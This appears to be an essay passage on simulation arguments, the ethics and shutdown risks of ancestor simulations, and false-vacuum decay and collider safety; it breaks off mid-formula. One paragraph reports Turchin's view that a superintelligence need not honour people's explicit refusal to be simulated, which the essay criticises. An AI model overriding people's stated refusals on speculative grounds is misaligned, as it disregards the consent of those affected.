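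Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay written to introduce a response in that journal, accepts that a universe like ours could not simulate another like it, but denies that this undermines Bostrom's basic premise. Vazza's calculation identifies a serious obstacle to simulating a planet in full physical detail. To refute Bostrom, he would also have to show that a less detailed simulation could not fool us, for example because scientists would eventually notice inconsistencies in it. That is very hard to show, because Bostrom allows the simulators to rewind the simulation and edit memories.

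In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out simulation by logic alone. They treat a final theory of physics as a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules for drawing conclusions. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that can express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues infer that no algorithm can capture all physical truth, and that nature must contain something non-algorithmic that determines the rest. A simulation is an algorithm, so they call the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

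They support this with problems in physics that no algorithm can solve in general, such as whether a quantum material has a gap between its lowest energy and the next. That result concerns idealised materials of infinite size, but a computer with enough time and memory can calculate the energy levels of any finite piece to any desired accuracy.

In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) replies that Faizal and colleagues have confused what a system can prove with what it can do. His example is Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules decide whether each square on a grid is on or off at the next step. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever settle down, but the game still runs, because a computer needs only the present grid to work out the next one. A universe could likewise follow an algorithm even if some questions about its future had no provable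 answer. To rule this out, one would have to show that nature solves an uncomputable problem to get from one moment to the next, and nobody has found a process that does. Redden's comment is a personal project rather than an established scholar's work, but the distinction is sound and answers Faizal and colleagues' main argument.

Unlike Vazza, Faizal and colleagues need to assume very little about the physics of the simulators' universe, but they do assume that the simulators' machines can do only what ordinary computers could do with enough time and memory. If nature contains something non-algorithmic, as their own theory holds, an advanced civilisation might learn to build it into a machine, and the proof would not apply to what that machine could simulate. An ancestor simulation also would not have to reproduce every truth about physics, because it would only need to give its inhabitants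 the experiences that people had the first time.

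## Whether to run ancestor simulations, and what could end ours

An ancestor simulation would recreate what people lived through, including plague, slavery and war. A civilisation able to run one would therefore have to decide whether it should, which depends partly on what it would gain.

### What simulators could learn

Historians can't rerun the past with one event removed to see, for example, whether the First World War still breaks out. Simulations that obeyed the laws of nature would let them do this. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene calls such simulations the "holy grail" for many kinds of research. Because a chance event could change the outcome of any single run, researchers would need to look for trends across a very large number of runs.

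The same method could help with policy. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, a report for the Sentience Institute, Saad (2023) suggests simulating many variations of the 21st century and counting how often nuclear war breaks out. Governments could also test ways of preventing nuclear war, or preview a technology that tends to destroy whoever invents it.

Much of this research could be done without conscious subjects. For example, Saad cites a 2022 study that simulated the effects of nuclear war on the world's food supply and estimated that five billion people would die after a large war between the United States and Russia. But some questions depend on what people would decide. Greene argues that simulated people would behave as real people do only if the processes behind their behaviour closely matched those of a human mind, so we should expect such simulated people to be conscious.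 If he is right, the simulations most useful for studying human choices are also the most likely to contain people who can suffer.

### Bringing back the dead

Turchin and Chernyakov, in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, propose simulating the past for a different reason, to revive the dead. In their view, a mind is information, so recovering that information would recover the person. Their proposed "resurrection-simulation" would take a dead person's DNA, re-create the conditions they grew up in, and correct the result against whatever else is known about their life.

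Turchin's *You Only Live Twice* describes the steps. A superintelligence collects every surviving trace of the past, including letters, videos and DNA from graves. It then runs human history from known starting conditions and steers it towards known outcomes, such as Homer writing the *Iliad*. When someone dies in the simulation, the superintelligence saves the state of their mind and later wakes them in an afterlife that at first resembles the one their religion led them to expect. Simulating one life already means simulating the hundreds or thousands of people that person dealt with, so simulating everybody is less wasteful than it sounds.

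However, most of the past has left no trace, and Turchin expects the uncertainty to grow exponentially with distance in time. If the records leave 100 independent yes-or-no facts about a woman's life unsettled, they are consistent with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different lives. A simulation that picks one of these at random will almost certainly produce someone other than her.

Turchin's answer relies on parallel worlds. Suppose the records show only that a man was called John S. and his surname was either Smith or Simpson. He was Smith in one world and Simpson in another, and in each world a superintelligence lets a random quantum event choose the name. Each world then splits into two equal branches, one with a Smith and one with a Simpson. Across both worlds, Smith and Simpson each get two halves, which is as much existence as each had before. With k equally likely candidates and k worlds, each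 candidate gets k × 1/k = 1, so none of them loses any existence. The superintelligences can't communicate between worlds, so each has to trust that the others are reasoning in the same way.

This works only if every candidate really lived in some world and the superintelligences there take part. Turchin accepts that some superintelligences might not, and that there may be no parallel worlds at all. Even if the plan works, John's friends will probably get a stranger who fits everything they remember about him. Turchin also makes the random choices within the simulated life instead of directly in the finished mind, so each of these strangers has to live through a whole life first. Otherwise, most of the results would have memories that don't fit their personalities.

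Even a perfect record of a dead person might not be enough to bring him back. Turchin and Chernyakov distinguish how similar two minds are from whether an exact copy of a person would be that person, which nobody knows how to test. Turchin's working answer is that if there is no soul, a copy that could find no difference from the inside is probably the same person. But a superintelligence could make two such copies from one record. Both would have an equal claim to be the dead man, yet they would be two people with separate lives, so being exactly like him cannot be enough to make someone him. Some people may not mind whether a copy is really them, as long as someone with their memories and character lives on.

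Turchin and Chernyakov point out that, if the aim is to comfort the bereaved, building a mind that meets the relatives' expectations would take far fewer resources than running an ancestor simulation. This would require no simulated history, but it would not benefit the dead.

### The case against repeating history

Resurrection by simulation would also make the dead suffer again. If years of abuse shaped someone's character, an accurate copy has to go through the abuse too. Turchin suggests switching off experience whenever pain passes some threshold and estimating its effects by other means. But he acknowledges that a superintelligence able to predict the effects of every experience without running it wouldn't need the simulation. Less suffering therefore means a less accurate copy. His threshold is also very high, around the pain of burning to death, so nearly all ordinary misery would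 remain.

Simulating history for research could do more harm than simulating it to watch, because research needs many more runs. The First World War killed well over ten million people. Someone who only wanted to watch the war would need one run, but a historian who simulated the period a thousand times to answer one question would cause billions of deaths if war broke out in most of the runs.

A civilisation that wanted more happy lives could create them without repeating history's atrocities. This makes a simulation of history hard to justify on the grounds that history also contains a great deal of happiness, or that most lives may have been worth living. Turchin replies that we look after terminally ill people, even though creating healthy new ones would be cheaper, because we have bonds with people who already exist. Those bonds are a good reason to care for the living, but it is much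 less clear that this reason extends to the dead, and it doesn't apply to the many simulated people who would never have lived here before.

Some people would refuse to be simulated. Turchin suggests replacing them with mindless stand-ins, but he also argues that refusing only makes them more likely to be resurrected by a hostile AI, so a superintelligence probably shouldn't take their refusal literally. A superintelligence that followed this argument would override an explicit refusal because of a speculative theory about parallel worlds.

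Ancestor simulations are only part of a wider danger. Saad lists several ways in which simulations could cause suffering on a catastrophic scale:

- Researchers could create vast numbers of suffering minds to study wars, evolution or the safety of AI systems.
- Players of computer games could send virtual soldiers to their deaths without realising that the soldiers had become conscious.
- Companies could keep virtual workers in a state of anxious, extreme focus because it made them more productive.
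- Someone could force digital minds to cooperate by threatening to move them into terrible simulations.
- A superintelligence could simulate people to predict their behaviour or test its own plans, with no regard for their interests.

Saad estimates about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible if technological progress continues over the next century. If they do, he gives about a 25% chance that nobody will run them in large numbers. Together, these figures imply about a 45% chance that someone will run thousands of them, each modelling at least tens of thousands of minds. These estimates are one philosopher's rough guesses, but the risk would be serious even if they were ten times too high.

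### Whether a ban would hold

Advanced civilisations might ban ancestor simulations as cruel, which is one way Bostrom's second alternative could be true. Saad gives a universally enforced ban on conscious simulations only about a 5% chance, again assuming that they become feasible. In one of his scenarios, some countries ban virtual labour on ethical grounds, investment moves to countries that allow it, and opposition dwindles. Ancestor simulations may be less profitable than virtual labour, so they might be easier to ban.

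A ban would still be hard to enforce. If simulating one history takes 10³⁶ operations, a machine with a trillionth of the power of Bostrom's planetary computer could run one in about 12 days, or about 3,000 in a century. One dissenter could hide such a machine, so even a ban that nearly everyone obeyed would be poor evidence that we are not simulated. The ban would still be worthwhile, because preventing 99% of simulations would prevent roughly 99% of the suffering in them.

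Greene points out that dissenters are a problem with any dangerous technology. A civilisation that survives nuclear weapons and destructive nanobots must have learned to stop individuals from using them, so it could presumably stop individuals from running simulations too. But those weapons threaten everybody, whereas a hidden simulation seems to harm only the people inside it, so a civilisation could be stricter about weapons than about simulations. Greene's main argument is that being lax about simulations would be a mistake, because running one might also endanger everyone outside it.

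### How running simulations could end our world

If we are simulated, every computer we build ultimately runs on our simulators' machine. If each simulated history started a thousand more, every history they ran would soon contain a thousand others, then a million, then a billion, and the load would eventually exceed the capacity of any finite machine. Greene notes that programmers today usually end a runaway program. The simulators could instead alter the simulation so that its computers failed or its people lost interest in building them, but then it would no longer show what people would really have done.

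If we programmed our own simulations to end before they started any of their own, that would be evidence that our simulators had done the same, so it would not make us safer.

Greene explores the decision through an imaginary computer scientist called Margaret, who has written a program to simulate her own past millions of times. The simulated Margarets can't tell that they are simulated, and the program ends any simulation in which Margaret chooses to run the program herself. Greene gives running it a value of 1 if she is real and −1 if she is simulated, and gives not running it a value of 0 in both cases. If r is the probability that she is simulated, given that she runs the program, the expected value of running it is

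(1 − r) × 1 + r × (−1) = 1 − 2r

This is positive only if r is below one half. But the real Margaret and the simulated ones have the same reasons for and against running the program. If this Margaret decides to run it, the real one probably did too, so there are millions of simulated Margarets and she is almost certainly one of them. If she decides against it, the real one probably did the same, so there are no simulations and she is probably real.

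Her choice is therefore evidence about her situation but not a cause of it. Under evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one would expect to be true if one learned one had done it, she should not run the program. Causal decision theory judges an act only by its effects. Some of its defenders would probably say it gives Margaret no stable answer, because running the program looks more dangerous as she leans towards it and safer as she leans against it. Greene thinks running it would be irrational in any case.

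The stakes would be far more lopsided for us than for Margaret. If losing our world is L times as bad as the research is good, running simulations is worthwhile only if the chance that they end our world is below 1/(L + 1). If L is a million, this threshold is about one in a million. If civilisations generally found Greene's argument convincing, hardly any would run ancestor simulations, and we would probably not be in one.

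Greene considers other technologies less risky because they need a limited amount of computing, whereas nested simulations multiply without end. But a limited amount could still be more than our simulators are willing to provide. Bostrom (2001) suggested in an email that simulators would probably often end a simulation once it needed a lot of computing, which would happen when its people reached an advanced stage. If so, a civilisation that filled galaxies with computers might be in danger even if it never simulated anyone.

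Saad also counts shutdown as a neglected catastrophic risk, and he doesn't think reducing it is hopeless. Its absence so far offers little reassurance, because if the galaxy is as empty as it looks, few civilisations have ever been in a position to trigger it. He considers deliberately causing a shutdown as a last resort to escape something worse, but warns that doing so too soon could itself be a catastrophic moral error.

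### Whether it is safe to look for signs of a simulation

In 2012, the physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage proposed a test of whether we are simulated. If our universe runs on a grid of points, they argued, the grid might leave traces in the highest-energy cosmic rays. Greene compares such a test to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. We would learn little from finding no grid, because a better simulation would hide it, and no experiment could prove that we are not simulated. Finding one would be a great discovery, but it might change our history so much that the simulation became useless for studying the simulators' past, and they might then end it.

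Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024), in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, reply that learning we live in a simulation would probably change ordinary life very little. We would still have wars and climate change, and perhaps most people already believe that someone created the world. A faulty experiment could also convince people in an unsimulated world that they were simulated. Simulators might therefore want to see how a society reacts to such news.

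They add that our simulators may be simulated themselves, and might then be especially curious about such a discovery. If there are n levels of reality, including the original, only one of the n − 1 simulated levels has real simulators directly above it. If we are equally likely to be on any simulated level, the chance that our simulators are real is 1/(n − 1), which is 1/2 with three levels and 1/10 with eleven. But this assumes that all the levels are equally populated. If nested simulations are rare, most simulated people have real simulators.

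The rest of their reply doesn't depend on that calculation, and it is convincing. Greene's argument works only if the simulators would lose interest in a history once its people discovered they were simulated, and it is at least as easy to imagine simulators who would find that history more interesting.

### Guessing what simulators want

Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, imagined quite different simulators. Judging by the simulations people make today, he guessed that perhaps the vast majority would be for entertainment. One example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated for a single guest from the future. The simulation might last only one night, so the simulated people would have no reason to save for retirement. It might also end early if the guest got bored, which would give them good reason to keep the guest amused.

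Most of us could not know that we were in that particular simulation, but Hanson thinks anyone who might be simulated should live more for today and care less about distant people, who may be little more than background. He also advises trying to take part in pivotal events, being entertaining, and keeping the famous people around you happy, in case one of them is a visiting simulator.

Greene assumes that simulators want an undisturbed experiment, while Hanson assumes they want a good show, so pleasing one kind of simulator could mean disappointing the other. Greene worries most about people discovering that they are simulated, but Hanson was unsure about the effect of this discovery. He suggested that a simulation might end when too many people in it became confident of being simulated, but added that too few might also be a problem, since real history presumably included many people who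 thought they were probably simulated.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the same mailing list, objected that such speculation depends heavily on the simulators' motives. Hanson (2001) quoted Finney's message in his reply. Greene answers this kind of objection by arguing that we don't need to know the simulators' motives. When the whole world could be lost, it is enough that today's practices make termination a realistic possibility. Pascal's wager holds that even a small chance of infinite reward justifies believing in God. Greene denies that his argument is a version of it, because he relies on finite values and on evidence about how people use simulations now.

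But if we know so little about the simulators, refraining may be dangerous too. We need to know how much more likely they are to end our world if we run simulations than if we don't, and simulators who wanted to study how simulation begins might end the worlds that never tried it. This objection weakens Greene's point about computing power least, since anyone with a finite machine has to care how much of it a simulation uses. But we have no idea how big the machine is, so the point gives us only a modest extra reason not to run ancestor simulations. The suffering inside them is a much stronger reason. Simulators' unknown motives give us almost no reason to avoid studying cosmic rays.

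Hanson's advice to care less about distant people is weaker still. If the chance that we are simulated is about 20%, as Bostrom once suggested, there is about an 80% chance that those people are as real as they seem. Even in a simulation, many of them might be conscious.

### The cosmic host

Simulators also appear in Bostrom's 2024 proposal about how a superintelligence should behave. It introduces the idea of a "cosmic host", a being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the scale of the cosmos. The host could include advanced alien civilisations, our simulators, or a god. Its members need not have met, because each might work out how the others would choose and act accordingly. Bostrom suggests that the host may have norms it wants others to respect in places it doesn't control. We might have moral reasons to follow them, as well as the practical reason that the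 host is far more powerful than we are. A superintelligence could probably discover these norms more easily than we could, so the host might want us to build one.

A critic writing in 2026 breaks the idea down into five assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be rational in a sense we can reason about, at least some of them must be able to coordinate over enormous distances, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences must give us a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to find out what they are. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 17%.

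Coordination between civilisations looks especially doubtful. A message takes years to travel between stars and usually millions of years between galaxies, so they would have little chance to negotiate. Some civilisations may prefer to hide, or may not care what happens elsewhere. If one is much stronger than the rest, it can impose its wishes, which would give us a practical reason to obey but no obvious moral one.

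Bostrom recommends humility towards the host, but it is hard to defer to norms that nobody knows. The critic also ran early tests on current language models, which tended to keep to human-centred values even when given written principles that favoured other values. These results are weak evidence of what a superintelligence would conclude.

A host that cared about suffering might well forbid ancestor simulations. But if we are living in one, the people running it have allowed all the wars and famines in our history, so their norms evidently permit such suffering. A superintelligence that took its norms from them would have no objection to repeating an atrocity. To object, it would have to rely on its own moral judgement.

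## How a false vacuum decays and whether ours is one

If our vacuum is false, the world could end without anyone, including any simulators, deciding to end it. A field in a false vacuum can tunnel through the ridge between its own valley and a deeper one. Every cubic metre of the field would have to tunnel through the same ridge, so the change is overwhelmingly more likely to start in one tiny bubble than to happen everywhere at once.

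### How a bubble forms

Suppose that a small ball of true vacuum appears inside the false one. It releases an energy ΔV for each unit of its volume, where ΔV is the difference in energy density between the two vacua. But the field has to cross the ridge somewhere between the inside and the outside, and this costs an energy σ for each unit of the ball's surface. Compared with undisturbed false vacuum, a bubble of radius R has a total energy of

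E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ΔV

A bubble smaller than the critical radius, R = 2σ/ΔV, lowers its energy by shrinking and soon vanishes, because the surface term dominates. Above that radius the volume term dominates and the bubble grows.

A bubble that appears by itself has to be larger still. Energy is conserved and the undisturbed vacuum has E = 0, so the new bubble must have E = 0 as well. This happens at R₀ = 3σ/ΔV, where the energy released inside exactly pays for the wall. To get there, the field has to tunnel through all the smaller sizes, which it lacks the energy to pass through in the ordinary way. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, treats the radius like the position of a single particle and adds up the resistance of the barrier at each size:

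B = 2 ∫₀^R₀ 4πR²σ √(1 − R²/R₀²) dR = 27π²σ⁴/(2ΔV³)

Mikhail Voloshin, Igor Kobzarev and Lev Okun worked out this exponent in 1974 by treating the radius in the same way, and Sidney Coleman's more general method from 1977 gives the same result. Bubbles form at a rate of γ = A·e^(−B) per unit of volume and time, where A depends on quantum fluctuations around the bubble and usually matters much less than B.

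Modest changes to σ or ΔV can change a false vacuum's lifetime enormously. In natural units, which set the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant ħ to 1, suppose σ = 1 and ΔV = 0.1. The critical radius is 20, the bubble appears at radius 30, and B is about 133,000, so e^(−B) is roughly 10⁻⁵⁷⁹⁰⁰. Doubling ΔV cuts B to an eighth, about 16,700, and makes decay more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as fast.

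The formula for B assumes that the wall is thin compared with the bubble, which is true only when the two vacua have nearly the same energy. It is therefore only a guide for the Higgs field, the field that gives other particles their mass and the main reason to suspect that our vacuum is false. The Higgs field's true vacuum could be far deeper than ours. In that case the bubble has no distinct wall, and the field weakens smoothly from the centre outwards. Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024), in *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, use an exponent that suits this case:

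B = 8π²/(3|λ|)

Here λ measures how strongly the Higgs field acts on itself, and it has to be negative for the decay to happen. The closer λ is to zero, the longer the vacuum lasts.

### How the bubble spreads

Once a bubble is free to grow, the energy it releases goes into its wall and speeds it up. Strumia's equations for a thin wall imply a speed of

v = c·√(1 − R₀²/R²)

The wall starts at rest, reaches 87% of the speed of light when the bubble's radius has doubled, and 99.5% when the radius has grown tenfold. A bubble in the Higgs field would start with a radius of about 10⁻³³ metres, so it would be moving at almost the speed of light long before it was as large as a proton. The first light from the bubble would stay ahead of the wall by less than the starting radius, so anyone in its path would have about 10⁻⁴¹ seconds of warning.

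Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* reports calculations by Dejan Stojkovic and colleagues in which stars and planets slow the bubble down. This might lengthen the warning, and astronomers might see a distinctive flash of light before the bubble arrives. Inside the bubble, the Higgs field would be much stronger, which would make electrons and other particles much heavier and upset the balance that lets atoms exist.

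Coleman and Frank De Luccia worked out in 1980 what gravity would do to the inside. Our vacuum has almost no energy, so a deeper one would have negative energy. Positive vacuum energy makes space grow exponentially at a rate χ, as in the seed of a laboratory universe. With negative energy of the same size, the scale factor inside the bubble instead follows

a ∝ sin(χτ)

where τ is the time since the bubble formed, measured inside it. Space there expands for a while, stops, and collapses completely after a time π/χ. If the vacuum energy had the size of about a thousand times the density of an atomic nucleus, this would take about nine microseconds. The Higgs field's true vacuum could be much deeper than that and so collapse much sooner. The wall would go on spreading outside all the while. Before this result, one could at least hope that the new vacuum might eventually contain some other kind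 of life, and Coleman and De Luccia remarked that it would not.

They also found that gravity can prevent decay. Negative energy curves the space inside a bubble, so the volume of a very large bubble grows only in proportion to its surface area. If ΔV is less than 6πGσ² (with c = 1), the energy released inside a bubble of any size is too small to form its wall.

The expansion of space limits how far a bubble can spread, just as it limits how far a spacecraft can travel. If dark energy is constant, a bubble that started here today would never get beyond the reachable universe. Scientific American describes a proposal by the physicist Ashoke Sen that humanity could survive vacuum decay by spreading out early enough for the expansion to carry some settlements beyond the reach of any one bubble.

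### Imitating vacuum decay in the laboratory

*Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2017) notes that tunnelling rates in a quantum field theory are nearly impossible to measure. Experimenters have therefore built systems that imitate a false vacuum. In 2024 Alessandro Zenesini and colleagues in Trento, Italy, reported an experiment with a superfluid, a fluid that flows without friction, made of extremely cold sodium atoms. They put the atoms in one magnetic state, then adjusted the conditions so that another state had less energy, with a barrier between the two. After a delay, bubbles of the lower-energy state appeared. The delay varied with the conditions as a formula based on Coleman's approach predicted, although heat, rather than pure quantum tunnelling, probably set off the bubbles.

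In 2025 Jaka Vodeb and colleagues used a quantum annealer, a machine whose quantum bits settle towards states of low energy. They set 5,564 of these bits to the higher-energy of two uniform states, and bubbles formed as runs of flipped bits. If each end of a run costs an energy w and each flipped bit releases ε, the run has zero total energy when its length is

n = 2w/ε

This is the one-dimensional version of the rule R₀ = 3σ/ΔV. The length has to be a whole number, so bubbles of certain sizes form much more easily than others. Vodeb and colleagues could also follow how the bubbles interacted after they formed, which is very hard to calculate.

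Both experiments support the theory of how bubbles form. But the experimenters chose the barrier and the energy difference, so their results can't show whether the Higgs field has a lower-energy state than its current one, or how high the barrier to that state is.

### Why the Higgs field may have a deeper valley

In empty space the Higgs field has a strength of 246 GeV. When the field is much stronger than this, its energy density is approximately

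V(h) ≈ λh⁴/4

where h is the strength of the field. If λ stayed positive, stronger fields would always have more energy, and this potential would have no deeper valley. But λ changes with energy, because the Higgs field interacts with fluctuations in the other fields. Bednyakov, Fedoruk and Kazakov (2025), in *On the renormalization-group analysis of the SM*, review the equations for this change, and the most important terms are

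dλ/d(ln μ) ≈ (24λ² + 12y²λ − 6y⁴)/(16π²)

Here μ is the energy, and y is how strongly the Higgs field couples to the top quark, the heaviest known particle. At an energy near the top quark's mass, λ is about 0.126 and y about 0.94. The terms in the bracket are then roughly 0.4, 1.3 and −4.6, so the top quark term dominates and λ falls by about 0.04 for each tenfold increase in energy.

At that rate λ would reach zero after three tenfold increases in energy, but it takes many more because the strong force, which holds quarks together, weakens y as the energy rises. Andreassen and colleagues calculate that y falls to about 0.4 at 3 × 10¹⁷ GeV, which makes the y⁴ term about thirty times smaller. By that energy λ has reached its minimum of −0.0138.

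Baratella and colleagues find that the Higgs potential turns negative at a field strength of about 10¹⁰ GeV, roughly 40 million times the field's present strength. *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (Hiller, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) puts this point at 2 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹¹ GeV. The exact point depends partly on a mathematical convention, whereas the depth of the potential's minimum does not, so the difference matters less than it looks. Our vacuum is false if either calculation is right and no unknown particles alter the potential.

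### How sure the measurements make us

The mass of the Higgs particle sets the starting value of λ, so a heavier Higgs would make the vacuum more stable. A heavier top quark would make it less stable. A stronger strong force would increase stability by weakening the top quark's influence faster. Hiller and colleagues calculate how much each measured value would have to change to make our vacuum completely stable if the others stayed the same.

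| Quantity | Measured value | Value needed for stability | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs mass | 125.20 ± 0.11 GeV | 127.85 GeV | 24 |
| Top quark mass, from how often collisions produce it | 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV | 171.10 GeV | 1.9 |
| Top quark mass, from fits to simulated collisions | 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV | 171.10 GeV | 5.1 |
| Strong coupling | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.1213 | 3.7 |

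The two values for the top quark's mass are almost the same, but one makes a stable vacuum look quite possible and the other seems to rule it out. Physicists get the more precise value by simulating collisions with different assumed masses and finding which simulation best matches real collisions. They are not sure exactly how the mass in the simulations relates to the mass in the equations for λ. Andreassen and colleagues cite early estimates of a mismatch of around 1 GeV, which would close most of the gap between the two values, and later estimates below 0.1 GeV, which would hardly matter.

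The uncertainty in the strong coupling makes the case for a false vacuum weaker than it appears from the table. Hiller and colleagues find that when they include it, even the more precise top mass is only about three standard deviations from stability. The errors in the top mass and the strong coupling may also be linked. The CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider measured the two together and found lower values for both. With those values, moving either one by about 1.5 standard deviations would make the vacuum stable.

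More recent measurements have not settled the question. In *Measurement of the top quark mass with the ATLAS detector* (2025), another team at the collider reports 172.95 ± 0.53 GeV, which is 3.5 standard deviations above the 171.10 GeV limit for stability. The same team used a rarer kind of decay in *Measurement of the top-quark mass using decays with a J/ψ meson* (2025) and got 172.17 ± 1.56 GeV, less than one standard deviation above the limit. *Measurement of the top-quark pole mass in dileptonic tt̄ + 1-jet events* (2025) cites a combined ATLAS and CMS value of 173.4 GeV, with an uncertainty of about 2 GeV, based on how often collisions produce top quarks.

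All these central values favour a false vacuum, so a false vacuum is more likely than a stable one if the known particles are the only ones that matter. Hiller and colleagues estimate that reducing the uncertainty in the top mass to 0.2 to 0.3 GeV would exclude stability at five standard deviations if the central value stayed the same. A future electron-positron collider could probably reduce the uncertainty to less than 0.1 GeV.

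### How long our vacuum should last

With λ at −0.0138, the exponent B is about 1,900, and e^(−B) is about 10⁻⁸²⁶. After allowing for quantum fluctuations, Andreassen and colleagues put the chance that a bubble would have reached us by now at about 10⁻⁶⁰⁶. In a revised version of their paper, they estimate the vacuum's lifetime at 10¹⁶¹ years and are 95% confident that it exceeds 10⁶⁵ years. Harvard University's *The Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* gives the figures from the 2018 journal version, which are 10¹³⁹ and 10⁵⁸ years.

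Baratella and colleagues found that earlier calculations had counted some fluctuations too many times. Correcting this raised the calculated decay rate by a factor of about a million, but the rate is still only about 10⁻⁸⁷¹ bubbles per billion years in a cubic gigaparsec, a cube about 3.3 billion light years on each side. The correction hardly matters, because changing the strong coupling by one standard deviation changes the rate by a factor of more than 10²⁰⁰.

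The Jožef Stefan Institute's *The Standard Model lifetime is slightly shorter* reports an early version of this result as a lifetime of 10⁷⁹⁰ years. This differs from 10¹⁶¹ apparently because the two figures use different definitions. Andreassen and colleagues take the fourth root of 1/γ, which is the time T in which a region about T light years across should produce about one bubble. This definition suits a universe that isn't expanding, where bubbles from ever farther away would have time to reach us.

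If dark energy is constant, however, a bubble that forms beyond the cosmic event horizon will never arrive. *Spontaneous symmetry breaking, gauge hierarchy and electroweak vacuum metastability* (2024) therefore uses the average wait for a bubble within a sphere of radius c/H, where H is the rate at which space expands:

τ = 3H³/(4πc³γ)

Baratella and colleagues' rate gives a lifetime of about 10²²⁷ years on the first definition and 10⁸⁷⁷ years on the second. The second definition fits our universe better and implies a constant hazard rate of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁷ per year, which is the chance that decay happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. Over the 10¹⁰⁰ years until the last black holes evaporate, the total chance of decay would be about 10⁻⁷⁷⁷.

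Andreassen and colleagues write that our universe will probably end in a collision with a bubble wall rather than by slowly freezing. On these figures, though, the universe would by then have been cold and dark for nearly all of its history. Spontaneous decay in the Higgs field would therefore hardly affect even Dyson's slowest plans for endless thought.

The vacuum also had to survive the hot early universe, when heat could have pushed the field over the ridge. Strumia explains that heat raises the ridge too, so decay would have been exponentially slow at any temperature. Random fluctuations during inflation might have been more dangerous, but that depends on which model of inflation is correct.

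In *Implications of the top (and Higgs) mass for vacuum stability*, Espinosa (2015) says our vacuum is long-lived because it is close to being completely stable. Andreassen and colleagues estimate that the vacuum would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds if the minimum of λ were −0.1. With the other quantities fixed, they find that only top masses between about 171.2 and 177.7 GeV give a vacuum that is false but long-lived. In Scientific American's *How the Higgs Boson Might Spell Doom for the Universe*, the physicist Paul Steinhardt asks, "Why is the universe just at this point?" Nobody knows whether this near-stability is a clue to deeper physics or a coincidence.

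### What unknown physics could change

All these lifetimes depend on the assumption that the known particles and forces are the only ones that matter up to about 10¹⁷ GeV. The Large Hadron Collider reaches about 10⁴ GeV, so new particles or forces might appear in the thirteen powers of ten between.

Undiscovered particles could make the vacuum more or less stable. Hiller and colleagues show that adding a simple field that interacts with the Higgs field can keep λ positive at all energies up to the Planck scale, where quantum gravity becomes important. Some versions would noticeably change how Higgs particles interact with each other, and experiments at the upgraded Large Hadron Collider could look for this. Heavy neutrinos, which might explain why ordinary neutrinos are so light, can instead make λ negative at lower energies. *Saving or Destroying the Universe with Axion-Like Particles* (2025)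 uses the requirement that the vacuum outlast the present age of the universe to limit how strongly axion-like particles, which are also hypothetical, can interact with known particles.

Very heavy particles usually have almost no effect at lower energies, but tunnelling is an exception. The field inside a bubble can become so strong that physics near the Planck scale affects it directly, and an unknown effect at that scale could make it easier to tunnel through the ridge. Branchina, Messina and Sher conclude in *Lifetime of the electroweak vacuum and sensitivity to Planck scale physics* that nobody can be sure of the vacuum's lifetime without knowing that physics. Andreassen and colleagues agree that unknown physics could destabilise the vacuum, so their calculation does not guarantee a minimum lifetime.

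The true vacuum may not involve the Higgs field. String theory needs extra dimensions of space, usually six, that are curled up too small to see. They can take many shapes, and fields resembling magnetic fields can thread through the holes in each shape, but only in whole-number amounts. Each combination of shape and amounts gives a different vacuum energy and often different particles. With ten possible amounts for each of 500 holes, there would be 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations, which physicists often quote as a rough estimate of the number of vacua. Our vacuum seems to have positive energy, and in string theory such a vacuum would almost certainly have a lower-energy state to decay into, even if the only one is a state in which the extra dimensions uncurl.

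This is a reason to think our vacuum is false even if the Higgs field turns out to be stable, but it is only as strong as the case for string theory, which no experiment has confirmed. It also gives little indication of when the decay would happen, because the barriers could be so high that our vacuum would last far longer than even the Higgs estimate. In the survey *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), experts disagreed substantially about whether our vacuum is false, and thought the answer depended mainly on theories that physicists have yet to develop.

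## The safety reviews of particle colliders

Even if our vacuum is false, it should last far longer than the stars, unless something sets off its decay early. In 1982 the physicists Michael Turner and Frank Wilczek published a short paper on whether our vacuum might be metastable. A particle collider packs a lot of energy into a tiny space, so people asked whether one could trigger the decay. Brookhaven, on Long Island in New York, and CERN, near Geneva, had to answer that question before starting new machines. They also had to consider whether a collision might make a black hole or a dangerous form of nuclear matter. So far, this is the only time that institutions have had to judge the risk of a cosmic catastrophe.

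### The cosmic-ray argument

In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees gave the standard answer to the worry that a particle collider could trigger vacuum decay. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting each other, stars and planets for billions of years, sometimes far more violently than particles collide in any collider. If such collisions could destroy the vacuum, one of them would have done so long ago.

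The most energetic cosmic ray on record, which a detector in Utah picked up in 1991, had an energy of about 3.2 × 10¹¹ GeV. When a fast particle hits one at rest, most of the energy goes into the forward motion of the debris, so only a small part can create anything new. For a proton of energy E hitting a proton at rest, the available energy is about

√(2E·mc²)

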